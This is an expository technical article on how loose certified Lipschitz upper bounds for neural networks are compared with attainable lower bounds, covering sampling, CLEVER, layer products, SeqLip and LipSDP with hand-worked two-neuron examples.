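# How loose certified Lipschitz bounds on neural networks are, measured against attainable lower bounds

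## Lipschitz constants and what the gap between bounds consists of

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 3, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most three times that distance, wherever the input started. A change to an image too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate neural network classify it wrongly, and a small Lipschitz constant limits how much such a change can affect the network's output.

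A feed-forward network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights and add a vector of biases, with activation functions, which act on each resulting number separately. The usual activation function is ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which has slope 1 when t is above zero (the neuron is "on") and slope 0 when t is below zero (the neuron is "off"). Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer of ReLUs between two matrices. Researchers therefore bound the true constant K from both sides. The certified upper bound U comes with a proof that K is no larger, and the attained lower bound L is a magnification that the network produces at known inputs. U and L can be very far apart. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz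 bound as an inductive bias*, cite published cases in which the simplest upper bound is loose by a factor of a hundred, and others in which the factor exceeds 10^20.

### Norms, regions and the Jacobian

A Lipschitz constant depends on how one measures distance and on which inputs one admits. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, leave both open in their definition:

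$$K(f, X) = \sup_{x \neq y \,\in\, X} \frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|_\beta}{\|x-y\|_\alpha}$$

Here α and β label the norms on the input and the output, and X is the set of admitted inputs. Most work uses either the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) or the largest change in any single coordinate (ℓ∞). The constant depends on this choice. For example, the function 3x₁ + 4x₂ has constant 5 in the Euclidean norm but 7 in ℓ∞, where a step of size 1 can move both coordinates by 1. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) gives the general rule that, for a network with one output and input changes measured in ℓp, K is the largest ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. A bound in one norm can be converted into a valid bound in the other, but it may become looser. With n inputs and one output, the ℓ∞ constant lies between the Euclidean constant and √n times it,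 so for the 784-pixel images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the conversion alone can loosen the bound by a factor of 28.

A Lipschitz constant is global when it is taken over the whole input space and local when it is taken over a smaller region. A local constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller. For example, ReLU has a global constant of 1 but a local constant of 0 on the negative numbers.

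K can be expressed through derivatives instead of comparisons between all pairs of inputs. The Jacobian of a network at an input is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and K equals the supremum of the Jacobian's norm over the region. K is no larger than this supremum because the change in output between x and y accumulates along the straight line joining them, at a rate no greater than the largest Jacobian norm on that line. K is no smaller because two points placed very close together along the most sensitive direction give a ratio of output change to input change as near to the Jacobian norm as one likes. ReLU networks have kinks where no derivative exists, but these occupy a set of measure zero, and Jordan and Dimakis handle them with a generalized Jacobian built from the derivatives at nearby smooth points.

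The identity requires the region to be convex, a condition that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* but Jordan and Dimakis omit. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere. On the two flat pieces alone, its derivative is zero everywhere, but its values differ by 1 between the pieces, so its Lipschitz constant is not zero. The omission doesn't affect the measurements of Jordan and Dimakis, because their experiments use cubes and balls, which are convex.

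### What each bound can prove

A classifier gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest. Let the margin m be the winning class's lead over a rival, and let K here be the Lipschitz constant of that lead as a function of the input. A perturbation of size ε can reduce the lead by at most Kε, so the rival cannot overtake while Kε < m. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) illustrates this with a double cone of slopes ±K that contains the margin function. K only needs to be valid near the input. Suppose m = 2 and K = 4, which guarantees safety out to a radius of 0.5. Someone who knows only the upper bound U = 40 can certify a radius of 0.05, which is valid but ten times smaller than K would allow. Someone who knows only the lower bound L = 1 and uses it in the same formula will get a radius of 2, which is unjustified because the lead could vanish at 0.5 along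 a direction the search never tried. Goodfellow (2018) wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, a criticism of the CLEVER score, which estimates the constant from sampled gradients.

Because the true Lipschitz constant K is at least the lower bound L, no improvement in the proof can bring the certified bound U below L, and U overstates K by at most the factor U/L.

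### Three ways of reporting the gap

The tightness ratio L/U is 100% when the bounds are equal, which gives K exactly. Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, measured a ratio of 53% for an image classifier trained with GloRo, a loss that takes the upper bound into account. Jordan and Dimakis, who could compute the exact constant of their small networks, give relative errors instead. On networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, the product of the layers' norms was 212.68% above the exact value, and the largest gradient in a random sample was 41.96% below it. Authors give very large gaps in orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, report a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier.

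If the upper bound U has relative error e₁ and the lower bound L has relative error e₂ (a negative number), the tightness ratio L/U is (1 + e₂)/(1 + e₁). The bounds differ by log₁₀(U/L) orders of magnitude.

| Measurement | As published | U/L | Tightness ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losch and colleagues, GloRo network | 53% | 1.9 | 53% | 0.28 |
| Jordan and Dimakis, 1s against 7s | +212.68%, −41.96% | 5.4 | 19% | 0.73 |
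| Khromov and Singh, ResNet50 | about 40 orders | 10^40 | 10^−38 % | 40 |

A relative error of 213% is worse than a tightness of 53%, but the difference is smaller than it looks from the two figures. Relative error is also asymmetric, because an upper bound can be too high by any percentage, while a lower bound can be at most 100% too low, however useless it is.

### Splitting the gap into factors

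A large U/L has several possible causes, and they call for different remedies. Write K for the global constant and K_R for the constant on the region R that the search for a lower bound covers. Then

$$\frac{U}{L} \;=\; \frac{U}{K}\cdot\frac{K}{K_R}\cdot\frac{K_R}{L}$$

The ratio U/K is the certificate slack, the factor by which the certified bound exceeds the true constant, and a better proof can reduce it. K/K_R is the domain factor. It can exceed 1 even when both bounds are exact, because U covers every possible input while the search covered only a region R, such as photographs, and the network may be steeper outside R. K_R/L is the search shortfall, which more searching can reduce. All three ratios are at least 1. If the certificate also covers only R, K_R replaces K in the slack and the domain factor drops out.

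Published gaps usually have more than one source. Jordan and Dimakis's 212.68% gap is between a global upper bound and the exact constant on balls of radius 0.1, so it includes the effect of the different domains as well as the slack in the certificate.

Khromov and Singh trained a ReLU classifier on points in a square, with both coordinates between −5 and 5. The product of the layers' constants was 389.1, and the largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 135.8, a gap of a factor of 2.86. They then evaluated the Jacobian at a million points across the whole square, and the largest norm was 144.2. The search shortfall is therefore about 1.06, and the remaining factor of 2.70 is certificate slack and domain factor together. A million points cover a square densely enough to make that estimate believable, but they would cover very little of a space with one dimension per pixel, so the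 shortfall is much harder to estimate for image classifiers.

Certificate slack divides once more. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a network with weight matrices W₁ to Wₙ is

$$J(x) = W_n\, D_{n-1}(x)\, W_{n-1} \cdots D_1(x)\, W_1$$

where each D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of one layer's neurons at the input x. For ReLU these are zeros and ones, and together they record the activation pattern. The difficulty lies in knowing which patterns some input actually produces. Scaman and Virmaux drop the question: they let every slope take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and maximize the norm over all such choices. Wang and colleagues call the result the formal Lipschitz constant, here F. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so F is at least K. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) makes the same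 substitution, and so, more recently, does *HiQ-Lip* (2025).

This gives U/K = (U/F) · (F/K). Call U/F the relaxation slack, since it comes from bounding F instead of computing it, and F/K the reachability slack, since it comes from patterns that no input can reach. The biases appear nowhere in F, although they help decide which neurons are on, and Wang and colleagues note that anyone who wants the true constant has to bring them back in. An estimator aimed at F, as LipSDP and most of its relatives are, can remove relaxation slack only. (A method that does use the biases may land below F, in which case U/F is less than 1 and the product still holds.)

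The layer-product bound, the estimate that takes the least computation, is the product of the norms of the weight matrices, ‖Wₙ‖ × … × ‖W₁‖. It is valid because the norm of a matrix product never exceeds the product of the norms, and a diagonal matrix of activation slopes between 0 and 1 has norm at most 1.

### Two networks worked by hand

A network with one input, one output and two hidden neurons can have relaxation slack without reachability slack, or the reverse. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) uses an example of each.

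The absolute-value network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its weight matrices, the column (1, −1) and the row (1, 1), each have Euclidean norm √2, so the layer-product bound is 2. If the ReLU slopes s₁ and s₂ vary freely in [0, 1], the Jacobian s₁ − s₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the formal constant F is 1. The true constant is also 1. The whole factor of 2 is therefore relaxation slack, which a method that computed F exactly would remove.

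The product bound is loose here because the directions of the two weight matrices don't match. The column sends the two neurons signals of opposite sign, while the row responds most strongly to signals of equal sign. The network can reach at most half the bound, which happens when one neuron is switched off. Scaman and Virmaux show that the product bound is exact only if every activation layer maps the direction that one matrix stretches most onto the direction that the next matrix stretches most. For wide layers where these directions are random, they find that each activation layer preserves at most 1/π of the stretch along them. If the other directions contribute negligibly, the product bound for a network with five linear layers, and so four activation layers, is about π⁴, or nearly 100, times too high.

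The dead-zone network is ReLU(x−1) − ReLU(−x−1). It is flat between −1 and 1 and rises with slope 1 on either side. The column is again (1, −1), but the row is now also (1, −1), so their directions match. The layer-product bound is 2, and the Jacobian with free slopes is s₁ + s₂, whose maximum is also 2. But one neuron is active only when x > 1 and the other only when x < −1, so they are never active together. The true constant is therefore 1, and the whole factor of 2 is reachability slack.

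Changing the signs of the biases gives the network ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(−x+1), which has the same weights. Both its neurons are on between −1 and 1, so its slope there really is 2. An estimator that ignores biases gives both networks the same bound, which must be at least 2 to be valid. Kuang and colleagues describe the effect as interference, in which biases determine whether neurons reach their steepest slopes at the same place and add up, or at different places.

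The gap can grow exponentially with depth. If d copies of the absolute-value network are chained, each feeding its output into the next, the function is still |x| and both the true and the formal constant are still 1, but the layer-product bound is 2^d. Merging adjacent linear layers does not lower the bound, because each merged matrix has norm 2, which equals the product of the two norms it replaces. Ten copies give a bound of 1,024, and 67 copies give one above 10^20.

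Under the same treatment, each copy of the dead-zone network widens the flat stretch, so d copies give a function that is zero between −d and d and has slope 1 outside. The true constant is again 1, but the formal constant is now also 2^d, so even a perfect solver for F would return 2^d. A search confined to inputs between −d and d would find a slope of zero everywhere.

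## How lower bounds are found and how far they can be trusted

A lower bound on a Lipschitz constant K needs only one example. If a network's Jacobian has norm 50 at some input, then K is at least 50, however that input was found. A poor search gives a lower bound that is too low but still valid. This kind of search can't show how much steeper the network gets at inputs it never tried.

### Jacobian norms at data points

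The simplest method uses backpropagation to compute the network's Jacobian at each training example and takes the largest Jacobian norm as the lower bound L. Khromov and Singh use this method throughout.

Dividing the distance between the outputs at two data points by the distance between the points also gives a valid lower bound, but usually a weaker one than the Jacobians give. This ratio can't exceed the largest Jacobian norm on the line joining the two points, and the points are usually far enough apart for steep and flat stretches to average out. Khromov and Singh computed both bounds for a small network trained on MNIST1D, a variant of MNIST with 40 numbers per input. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the Jacobian bound was 19.39 and the pairwise bound was 8.84. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the size of the data set.

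Jacobians of large classifiers take a lot of computation. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.2 million training images, and each Jacobian is a 1,000 by 150,528 matrix. Khromov and Singh estimate that a full pass over these images takes almost as much computation as training ResNet50, so they used 200,000 of them. To measure the error this introduces, they computed the Jacobian norm at every training image for the smaller ResNet18 and then drew random subsets. The maximum was on average 21% below the full-set maximum with 50,000 images, 10.5% below with 200,000, and 6% below with 400,000. These errors are trivial next to a gap of many orders of magnitude, but they would matter for a network whose tightness ratio is 80%. The maximum was also still rising by about five percentage points with each doubling, and there is no reason it would stop rising once every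 image in the collection was included.

### Sampling a region

To find a lower bound over a ball or cube of inputs, researchers can evaluate the Jacobian at points spread over that region. *ExLipBaB* (2026), which presents an exact algorithm for small networks, uses a grid of such points to get a starting value. For a network that rates wines from 11 measurements, evaluating five million grid points took 2.65 seconds and gave a lower bound of 1.677.

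In 11 dimensions, five million points amount to only about four values per measurement, since 4^11 is already 4.2 million. The starting value also saved the exact algorithm very little work, eliminating only one subproblem on a wider network for the same data.

### Gradient ascent on a pair of inputs

An optimizer can search for inputs where the network is steep, rather than relying on sampling to find them. However, maximizing the Jacobian norm by gradient ascent fails for ReLU networks. A ReLU network is linear wherever its activation pattern stays the same, so its Jacobian is constant there and the gradient of the norm is zero. Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022) had this problem in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms* when they tried to train networks to a prescribed Lipschitz constant, so they used a smoother activation function.

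The ratio of output change to input change for two separated points does vary as either point moves. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced GloRo, maximize it directly:

$$\max_{x_1,\,x_2}\ \max_i\ \frac{|m_i(x_1)-m_i(x_2)|}{\|x_1-x_2\|}$$

Here mᵢ(x) is the network's score at input x for the class it predicts at x₁, minus its score at x for a rival class i. The search starts from two random test images and updates both for 7,500 steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimizer. Leino and colleagues repeat this from 100 starting pairs and report the largest ratio.

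The output in this formula is the difference between two class scores, which is the quantity that matters for certification. The upper bound must be for the same output. In the Euclidean norm, this difference can change up to √2 times as fast as the whole vector of scores, so dividing a lower bound for the difference by an upper bound for the vector could give a tightness ratio above 100%.

For local constants, Leino and colleagues fix a test image x₀ and a radius ε and run the search for 5,000 steps. After each step, they move any point that has left the ball of radius ε around x₀ to the nearest point inside it. They report the mean over 100 test images, which is a lower bound on the average local constant but gives little information about the largest one. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the global search reached 140 and the local searches averaged 17.

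The global search doesn't require its points to look like images, but it always starts from test images and climbs from there. It can therefore stop at a local maximum when a much higher one exists elsewhere.

### Extreme-value estimates

CLEVER, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced, tries to get past the largest sampled gradient by extrapolating from the samples. It estimates the local constant of the lead g of one class over another, as follows:

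1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the image, compute the norm of g's gradient at each and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Its cumulative distribution function is exp(−((a−y)/b)^c) for y below a, and 1 from a upwards, so a is the largest value the distribution allows.
4. Take the fitted a as the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score, an estimate of the safe radius, is g(x₀)/a, capped at the radius of the ball.

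The justification for fitting a reverse Weibull distribution is a theorem about the maxima of large samples. If the distribution of these maxima, suitably rescaled, converges to a limit, the limit belongs to one of three families, of which only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a ReLU network, because the network has finitely many activation patterns, so its gradient norm takes finitely many values. With enough samples, every batch would return the highest of these values. The fit is therefore an approximation for moderate batch sizes. In the CLEVER paper, a standard goodness-of-fit test accepted it for nearly all the images, which is evidence about the sampled gradients but not about steep regions that the samples missed.

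The fitted a can't be smaller than any of the maxima, so it is never below the plain sampled bound. But it is not a bound on K in either direction. It may exceed K, because no input is known to reach it, and it may fall short of K if the samples missed the steepest region. Jordan and Dimakis compared CLEVER with exact values and found it 37% too low on one set of networks and 28% too high on another.

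CLEVER's own experiments also show that some of its estimates were too low. An adversarial attack searches for a nearby input that the network classifies wrongly. If the correct class leads by m and an attack erases that lead at distance r, the lead has changed at an average rate of at least m/r, so a successful attack gives a valid Lipschitz lower bound. Whenever the CLEVER score is larger than r, its estimate a must be smaller than m/r and so smaller than K. With the least likely class as the target and distances in the Euclidean norm, this happened for 25% of the images on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and for 4% on two others. The shortfalls were mostly small, but they occurred even though CLEVER extrapolated each estimate from half a million sampled gradients.

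An older extreme-value method, which Wood and Zhang published in 1996, samples slopes between pairs of points instead of gradients, and it did much worse than CLEVER. On a classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it estimated an average safe radius of 2.63 for the least likely target class, but attacks succeeded at an average distance of 0.84. CLEVER's average estimate was 0.16.

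Goodfellow constructed a function whose Lipschitz constant sampling can badly underestimate. Rounding an input to 256 levels turns the identity function into a staircase, whose slope is zero except at the jumps. Replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp makes the staircase Lipschitz continuous. If the ramps take up a millionth of the input range, their slope is a million. Yet for a function of one input, there is a 60% chance that all 512,000 samples land on the flat parts and give an estimate of zero. Narrower ramps raise the true constant and make samples less likely to land on them.

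Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know what their network contains and can therefore treat the staircase as the identity during backpropagation. When they did this for an ImageNet classifier with coarsely rounded inputs, the average score for the runner-up class was 0.10, against 0.14 without the rounding, so the rounding no longer made the network look safer. The reply addresses flat spots added on purpose, but not Goodfellow's further complaint that CLEVER fails silently, so that a user with a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or CLEVER missed a steep region. The substitute gradients also belong to a different function, so even the largest of them doesn't give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the network with the staircase.

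*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that one can't estimate an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant without sampling every possible input. One can, however, construct a lower confidence bound, which stays below the constant with a chosen probability. Such a bound is useful when evaluations of the function are noisy. A network's outputs aren't noisy, so a slope computed from them is certain to be a lower bound, apart from the numerical errors discussed below.

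### Khromov and Singh's checks on their data-based bound

Khromov and Singh argue that the largest Jacobian norm over the training data is close to the effective Lipschitz constant, their term for the constant over the data distribution and its neighbourhood. Their clearest evidence is the two-dimensional toy problem, where the largest norm at the 45 training points was only 6% below the largest in a dense sample of the whole square. They explain that the gap is small because the classifier changes fastest near the boundaries between classes, and some of the training points lie close to those boundaries.

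They also evaluated the Jacobian on a square twice as wide and got the same maximum. This may be weaker evidence than it looks, because Khromov and Singh describe their fully connected networks as having no biases. If the toy classifier followed that design, doubling an input doubles every activation in the network. The Jacobian is then the same at all points on a ray from the origin, so a wider square adds no new Jacobians. The search would in effect cover only the angle, which 45 training points sample fairly well. The search for an image classifier can't be reduced to a single variable in this way.

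A test on ImageNet averaged pairs of images drawn from the 1,000 training images with the highest Jacobian norms on ResNet18. The blended images had higher norms than the training images, but by less than a factor of two. A similar test on MNIST1D, with about a million blends of training and test inputs, gave a value much closer to the lower bound than to the upper bound.

Adversarial inputs made even less difference. Khromov and Singh attacked the training images of six CIFAR-10 networks and recomputed the largest Jacobian norm at the perturbed images. It rose on three networks, by at most 4.5%, and fell on the other three. But the attack was designed to cause misclassification, and the inputs that do this best need not be the ones where the Jacobian norm is largest. Khromov and Singh also tested out-of-distribution inputs, made by adding random noise to MNIST1D examples, and the bounds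 again barely changed.

All these tests on real data sets stay near the data or between data points, and none of them moves towards inputs where the network is steeper. They make it believable that the data-based bound is within a small factor of the effective constant. They are much weaker evidence about the global constant K, which is what the layer product bounds, because every data point and every blend of data points could lie in a flat stretch like the one in the dead-zone network. For ResNet50, the two bounds are about 40 orders of magnitude apart, and a factor of two near the data doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from a loose certificate and how much from steepness far from any photograph.

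### Lower bounds that are false

A computed lower bound can also be too high, in which case it isn't a lower bound at all. One cause is the way software differentiates a ReLU at its kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example

$$I(x) = 2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The function I(x) = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is 2x − x for positive x and 2x + (−x) for negative x, so I(x) = x everywhere and the Lipschitz constant is 1. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, so at x = 0 both ReLU terms drop out of the derivative and PyTorch returns a slope of 2. Anyone who included x = 0 in a search for the largest slope would report a lower bound twice the true constant.

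The problem arises because both neurons have their kink at the same input. The chain rule assigns each neuron a slope separately, and no nearby input has that combination of slopes. Jordan and Dimakis rule this out with a condition they call general position. It concerns the set of inputs, for each neuron, at which the number entering its ReLU is zero. In a network with n inputs, the sets for any k neurons must intersect in a finite union of polytopes of dimension n − k. With two inputs, for example, the sets are bent lines, two of them may cross at isolated points, and three may never meet at one point. With a single input, no two neurons may share a kink, so I(x) violates the condition.

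Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for a network in general position, the chain rule always returns an element of the generalized Jacobian, whichever slope between 0 and 1 the software assigns at a kink. The norm of that element is then a valid lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. They also prove that networks outside general position have measure zero among all possible weights and biases, so a network with randomly perturbed parameters is almost surely in general position.

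Some real designs constrain the parameters, for example by leaving out biases. Without biases, all the first-layer kinks pass through the origin, so a network with more first-layer neurons than inputs violates the condition there. If no neuron receives exactly zero at the chosen input, the network is smooth at that point and the chain rule is correct. In practice, it is enough to check this and move the input slightly if necessary.

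Rounding causes the other kind of false bound, in ratios computed from pairs of inputs. Single-precision numbers near 10 are about 0.00000095 apart. If a function has slope 0.1 everywhere and values near 10, two inputs that differ by 0.000001 should give outputs that differ by 0.0000001. That difference is too small to store, so the computer records either no change or one full step. In the second case the computed ratio is 0.95, more than nine times the true constant. Goodfellow makes the more general point that every function on a digital computer is either constant or not Lipschitz continuous, because its values change in jumps.

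Gradient ascent is prone to this problem because it favors large ratios whatever their cause. The objective that Leino and colleagues publish sets no minimum distance between the two points, so they can drift together. Weng and colleagues point out that CLEVER avoids finite differences by using backpropagation, which can also be used to check a suspicious ratio. If the ratio is real, some point on the line between the two inputs has a Jacobian norm at least as large. Evaluating Jacobians along that line will either confirm the bound, and perhaps raise it, or show that the ratio was a rounding error.

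### Why search gets harder with input dimension

The steepest slope of a ReLU network holds throughout a region of inputs, so random sampling finds it as soon as one point lands in that region. If the region takes up a share v of the search volume, N samples all miss it with probability (1 − v)^N. A region half as wide as the search cube along every axis fills a quarter of the volume in two input dimensions and one part in 2,048 in 11. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it fills about one part in 10^236, so no feasible number of samples would find it.

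*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) derives a guarantee for the worst case, a function that is steepest at a single point. With N random samples and n inputs, the probability that no pair of samples gives an estimate within δ of the true constant is at most 3·exp(−Nκδ^(2n−1)), where κ depends on n. If δ = 0.1 and κ is ignored, a useful guarantee takes thousands of samples with two inputs and about 10^21 with 11. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) also notes that estimating the constant gets harder as the dimension grows, whatever the function.

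Piat and colleagues saw the effect on networks they had built to have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The estimate from a random search over pairs of inputs fell further below 1 as the input dimension grew, but its accuracy didn't depend on the number of layers. So if U/L grows as layers are added while the input dimension stays fixed, a failing random search is a less likely explanation than if the images had grown larger. The researchers ran each size only once and warn that these networks are unusually easy for some estimators, so the experiment supports the trend more than any particular number.

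Gradient ascent depends less on luck than random sampling does, but it can still fall short of K. Leino and colleagues found that their GloRo networks had lower tightness ratios on data sets with larger images. They caution that the search also gets harder in higher dimensions, so the lower ratios may be partly due to weaker lower bounds. A high ratio means the upper bound must be tight, however crude the search was. At 90%, for example, U is at most 11% above K.

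For networks with random weights, lower bounds can be proved instead of searched for numerically. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) derives lower bounds that match its upper bounds for sufficiently wide networks without biases. For deep networks, the proof uses differences between outputs at chosen inputs, the same quantity that Leino and colleagues maximize numerically. The bounds hold with high probability over the random weights, so they don't carry over to a trained network.

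## How certified upper bounds are computed

A certified bound must hold for every input, including those no search has tried. Each method therefore bounds the steepness of a simplified description of the network that is at least as steep as the network itself. The methods differ in what the description leaves out. Two networks from the first section show the effect of these omissions. They are the absolute-value network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the dead-zone network, ReLU(x−1) − ReLU(−x−1), and both have a true Lipschitz constant of 1.

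### Layer products

The layer-product bound needs only the norm of each weight matrix. For Euclidean distances this is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix M stretches any vector. Power iteration computes it by starting from a random vector v, replacing v with MᵀMv, rescaling the result to length 1 and repeating. Each round increases the share of v that lies along the direction M stretches most, so the length of Mv approaches the norm. A convolutional layer's matrix is too large to write out, but Scaman and Virmaux observe that MᵀMv is the gradient of ½‖Mv‖², which automatic differentiation can compute without forming the matrix. This makes the bound practical to compute for almost any network.

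Power iteration approaches the norm from below, because a matrix can't stretch a vector of length 1 by more than its norm. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose norm is 2, starting from a vector with equal components gives estimates of 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997. Stopping before convergence therefore gives a slightly low estimate, and the errors multiply across layers. If the estimate is 1% low at each of 50 layers, the product is 39% too low and may no longer be above K. This matters when training has made the layer product nearly equal to K, but hardly matters when the product is many orders of magnitude larger.

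Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) mentions it as an option for convolutional layers. It repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. It then computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and takes the root that undoes the repeated squaring. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so every stage gives a valid upper bound. For the same diagonal matrix, the successive bounds are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

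Bounding a network with branches requires adding bounds as well as multiplying them. Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip goes through the network's operations in order. For each input to an operation, it multiplies the bound already found for that input by the operation's largest possible derivative with respect to it, then sums these products to bound the result. A residual block, which adds g(x) to its input x, gets a bound of 1 plus the bound for g.

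A layer product discards directions and biases, and it also does not use the fact that ReLU slopes are never negative. Syed and Hu point out that the bound holds for any activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The absolute value is one such function. If it replaced ReLU in the absolute-value network, the same weights would compute |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, and the layer-product bound of 2 would be exact.

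### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux's second method, SeqLip, considers each activation layer together with the weight matrices on either side of it. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as W = PΣQᵀ, where P and Qᵀ preserve lengths and the diagonal matrix Σ does all the stretching. SeqLip cuts every inner weight matrix in the middle of Σ and gives the square root of Σ to the activation layer on each side. For a network with n weight matrices, the bound is

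$$U=\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\ \max_{s\in[0,1]^{n_i}}\left\|\tilde\Sigma_{i+1}Q_{i+1}^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,P_i\tilde\Sigma_i\right\|$$

Here nᵢ is the number of neurons in hidden layer i, and s contains their slopes. The matrix Σ̃ is Σ for the first and last weight matrices and the square root of Σ for those in between.

With a single hidden layer, SeqLip has only one factor and returns the formal Lipschitz constant F, which is 1 for the absolute-value network and 2 for the dead-zone network. In deeper networks it also discards information about how distant layers interact, because each factor is computed for the worst direction at its own activation layer. This does not always loosen the bound. For d chained copies of the absolute-value network, with adjacent linear layers merged, every factor is 1, so SeqLip returns 1 at any depth, while the layer product is 2^d.

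Maximizing over the slopes takes the most computation. The norm is a convex function of s, so its maximum over the cube is at a corner, where every slope is 0 or 1. For a layer of 20 neurons, the cube has about a million corners, and Scaman and Virmaux use brute force up to roughly that width.

For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use Greedy SeqLip, which searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent. The search can stop at a local maximum and return a factor that is too small. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) points out that the product may therefore be below K. Scaman and Virmaux found an error of at most 1% wherever they could compute the optimum, but they could only do so for narrow layers. For very large layers they also keep only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix, which again can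 only lower the factors. Their figure of 5.45 million for AlexNet, an early image classifier with a layer product of 36.2 million, is therefore an estimate rather than a certified upper bound.

### LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues' LipSDP bounds all the layers together. The first case is a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ applies an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1 to each neuron. If two inputs differ by δx, the values entering the activation functions differ by δv = W₁δx. The values leaving them differ by δz, so the network's outputs differ by W₂δz. The biases cancel in both δv and W₂δz, so the method doesn't use them from this step on.

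Between any two points, the average slope sᵢ of neuron i lies in [0, 1]. Since δzᵢ = sᵢδvᵢ,

$$\delta z_i(\delta v_i-\delta z_i)=s_i(1-s_i)\,\delta v_i^2\ \ge\ 0$$

Multiply each of these inequalities by a number λᵢ ≥ 0 and add them up. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the sum is δzᵀΛ(W₁δx − δz) ≥ 0. The aim is to show that ‖W₂δz‖² ≤ ρ‖δx‖², which gives the bound U = √ρ. It is enough to find multipliers for which

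$$\rho\|\delta x\|^2-\|W_2\delta z\|^2\ \ge\ 2\,\delta z^\top\Lambda(W_1\delta x-\delta z)\qquad\text{for all }\delta x,\ \delta z$$

because the right-hand side is at least zero for every pair of differences that the network can produce. Both sides are quadratic, so the condition is equivalent to a matrix inequality:

$$\begin{bmatrix}-\rho I & W_1^\top\Lambda\\ \Lambda W_1 & W_2^\top W_2-2\Lambda\end{bmatrix}\preceq 0$$

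Here ⪯ 0 means the matrix has no positive eigenvalues. The unknowns ρ and λᵢ appear linearly in the matrix, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose global minimum standard solvers can find.

Both example networks are small enough to solve by hand. Their two neurons are mirror images, so if the multipliers (λ₁, λ₂) work then so do (λ₂, λ₁) and the average of the two, and we can give both neurons the same multiplier λ. Let p = δz₁ + δz₂ and q = δz₁ − δz₂. The output of the absolute-value network changes by p, and the condition becomes

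$$\rho\,\delta x^2-2\lambda q\,\delta x+\lambda q^2+(\lambda-1)p^2\ \ge\ 0$$

This holds for all δx, p and q exactly when λ ≥ 1 and ρ ≥ λ. The smallest ρ is 1, so LipSDP gives U = 1, which is exact.

The output of the dead-zone network changes by q instead, so the condition is

$$\rho\,\delta x^2-2\lambda q\,\delta x+(\lambda-1)q^2+\lambda p^2\ \ge\ 0$$

Now λ must exceed 1 and ρ must be at least λ²/(λ−1). The smallest allowed ρ is 4, at λ = 2, which gives U = 2. This bound is twice the true constant because LipSDP doesn't use the biases, which keep the two neurons from ever being on together.

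The LipSDP bound is never below F, because its inequality holds for all slopes between 0 and 1, including those that no input produces. It can be above F, because a single set of multipliers has to work for every δx and δz.

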